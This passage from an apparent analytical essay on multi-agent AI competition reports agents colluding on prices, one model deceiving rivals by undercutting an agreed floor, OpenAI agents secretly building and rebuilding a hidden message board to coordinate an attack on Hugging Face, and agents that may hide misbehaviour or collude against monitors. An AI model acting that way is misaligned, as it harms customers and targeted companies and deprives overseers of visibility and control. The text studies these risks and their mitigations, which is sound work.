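Agreements can also fail because nothing holds the agents to them, which is known as the commitment problem. A TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes gives a simple example from another vending simulation, in which agents bought drinks for $1.50 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge no less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers charge $2.15 and split the customers equally, each earns 65 cents from a third of the customers, or about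 22 cents per customer overall. If one seller charges $2.14 and everyone buys from the cheapest seller, it earns 64 cents per customer.

When such agreements hold, customers pay higher prices. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still colluded by matching one another's prices on a public list, so removing the channel is not enough to prevent collusion when agents can see each other's prices.

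Settlement and collusion are both agreements to stop a competition that harms the agents in it. Nobody outside the fight loses when agents stop sabotaging each other's programs, but when sellers stop cutting prices, their customers lose what the sellers gain. An operator should therefore be more willing to open a channel between agents that share a server than between agents that sell to the same public.

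Agents that share a system may agree on something their operator doesn't want. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that set up a hidden message board during a security test and used it to coordinate a real attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents later rebuilt it. OpenAI had switched off some monitoring for the test and weakened the models' tendency to refuse such work, so ordinary agents may be less likely to do this. But the case shows that an operator can't assume agents have no way to communicate just because it didn't give them one.

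Anderson cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which warns that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. That is a reason to test agents in the groups in which they will work, since testing each seller alone, for example, would not reveal a cartel.

A safer channel leads to a person with the authority to decide. The language agents often asked for this. A manager could have chosen the target language in a minute, and the other two users would have known that their requests had been rejected. The drawback is that agents can do a lot of damage before anyone answers. The operator could limit the damage by having the system freeze the disputed files as soon as any agent reports a conflict.

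### Penalties

A penalty reduces the expected gain from an attack by the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the earlier raiding example, the loot had to exceed 14 units to justify an attack that succeeds half the time. A penalty of 10 units with a 50% chance of detection raises that threshold to 24. If the attacker learns to halve its chance of being caught, the threshold falls to 19.

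None of the experiments in this section varied a penalty, so its effect on deployed agents is untested. A fine can deter only an agent that loses something by it. The fine can be subtracted from a reinforcement learner's reward, but a language-model agent would have to care about its budget or about continuing its task. Knowing that an act is wrong doesn't always stop an agent from attempting it. In Vending-Bench Arena, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then proposed it, though it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

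The main objection to penalties is that they encourage agents to hide bad behaviour. Anderson argues that adding another model to watch for such behaviour won't solve the problem as long as it still earns a high reward, because training will favour agents that hide it better or collude against the monitor. A penalty may also fall on the wrong agent. In the fight over shared limits, many agents both attacked and defended themselves, and a rule against stopping other programs would have punished both acts equally.

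Charging for use avoids some of these problems. The operator of a job queue can charge by the number of requests without judging whether an agent means harm, and the charge discourages flooding either way. But agents with large budgets can still crowd out the rest, even when their jobs matter less.

### Rewards that do not pay for harming rivals

The last measure changes what agents want. Spite makes agents arm more as well as making them harder to settle with. If each agent in the contested-pool model counts a unit its rival gets as a loss of s units, a unit won from the rival is worth 1 + s, and the equilibrium becomes

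G* = m(1 + s)Z / (4β)

With m and β at 1 and a pool of 100, this gives:

| What the agent values | s | Arming per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its lead over its rival | 1 | 50 |
| Its own goods, less half its rival's | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Its own goods only | 0 | 25 |
| The pair's total goods | −1 | 0 |

Instructing or training agents to beat each other therefore doubles the resources they put into fighting. The instructions in Vending-Bench Arena are close to the case in the top row, and they also threaten to shut down the losers. A simple test would be to rerun it with instructions only to maximise profit and see whether deception and threats become rarer. The prediction for price-fixing is less clear, because an agent that cares only about its lead gains nothing from a cartel that enriches everyone equally.

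The change to Opus 4.8's training fits the predicted direction if the training that Anthropic removed had rewarded gains at others' expense. But an agent that never learns to deal with hostile agents may be easier to cheat as well as more honest. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors on both Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that report, identifies the missing training as the likely cause.

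Training can create competition that nobody intended. Anderson points out that if a developer rewards each member of a team for its apparent contribution, agents gain by claiming credit for others' work or by hiding their own so that nobody can copy it. This behavior is a form of appropriation, even though the team's members supposedly share a goal.

Rewarding agents only for the group's total would remove this incentive, and in the formula it eliminates arming. But an agent can then leave the work to its teammates, as some of the farmers did in the agriculture simulation. It may also become too willing to follow the group. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders as members of a team played an important part in the attack on Hugging Face, because it taught them to defer to other agents. Agents trained that way may seldom fight each other over computing power,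 but they may abandon their own task when the group pursues something else.
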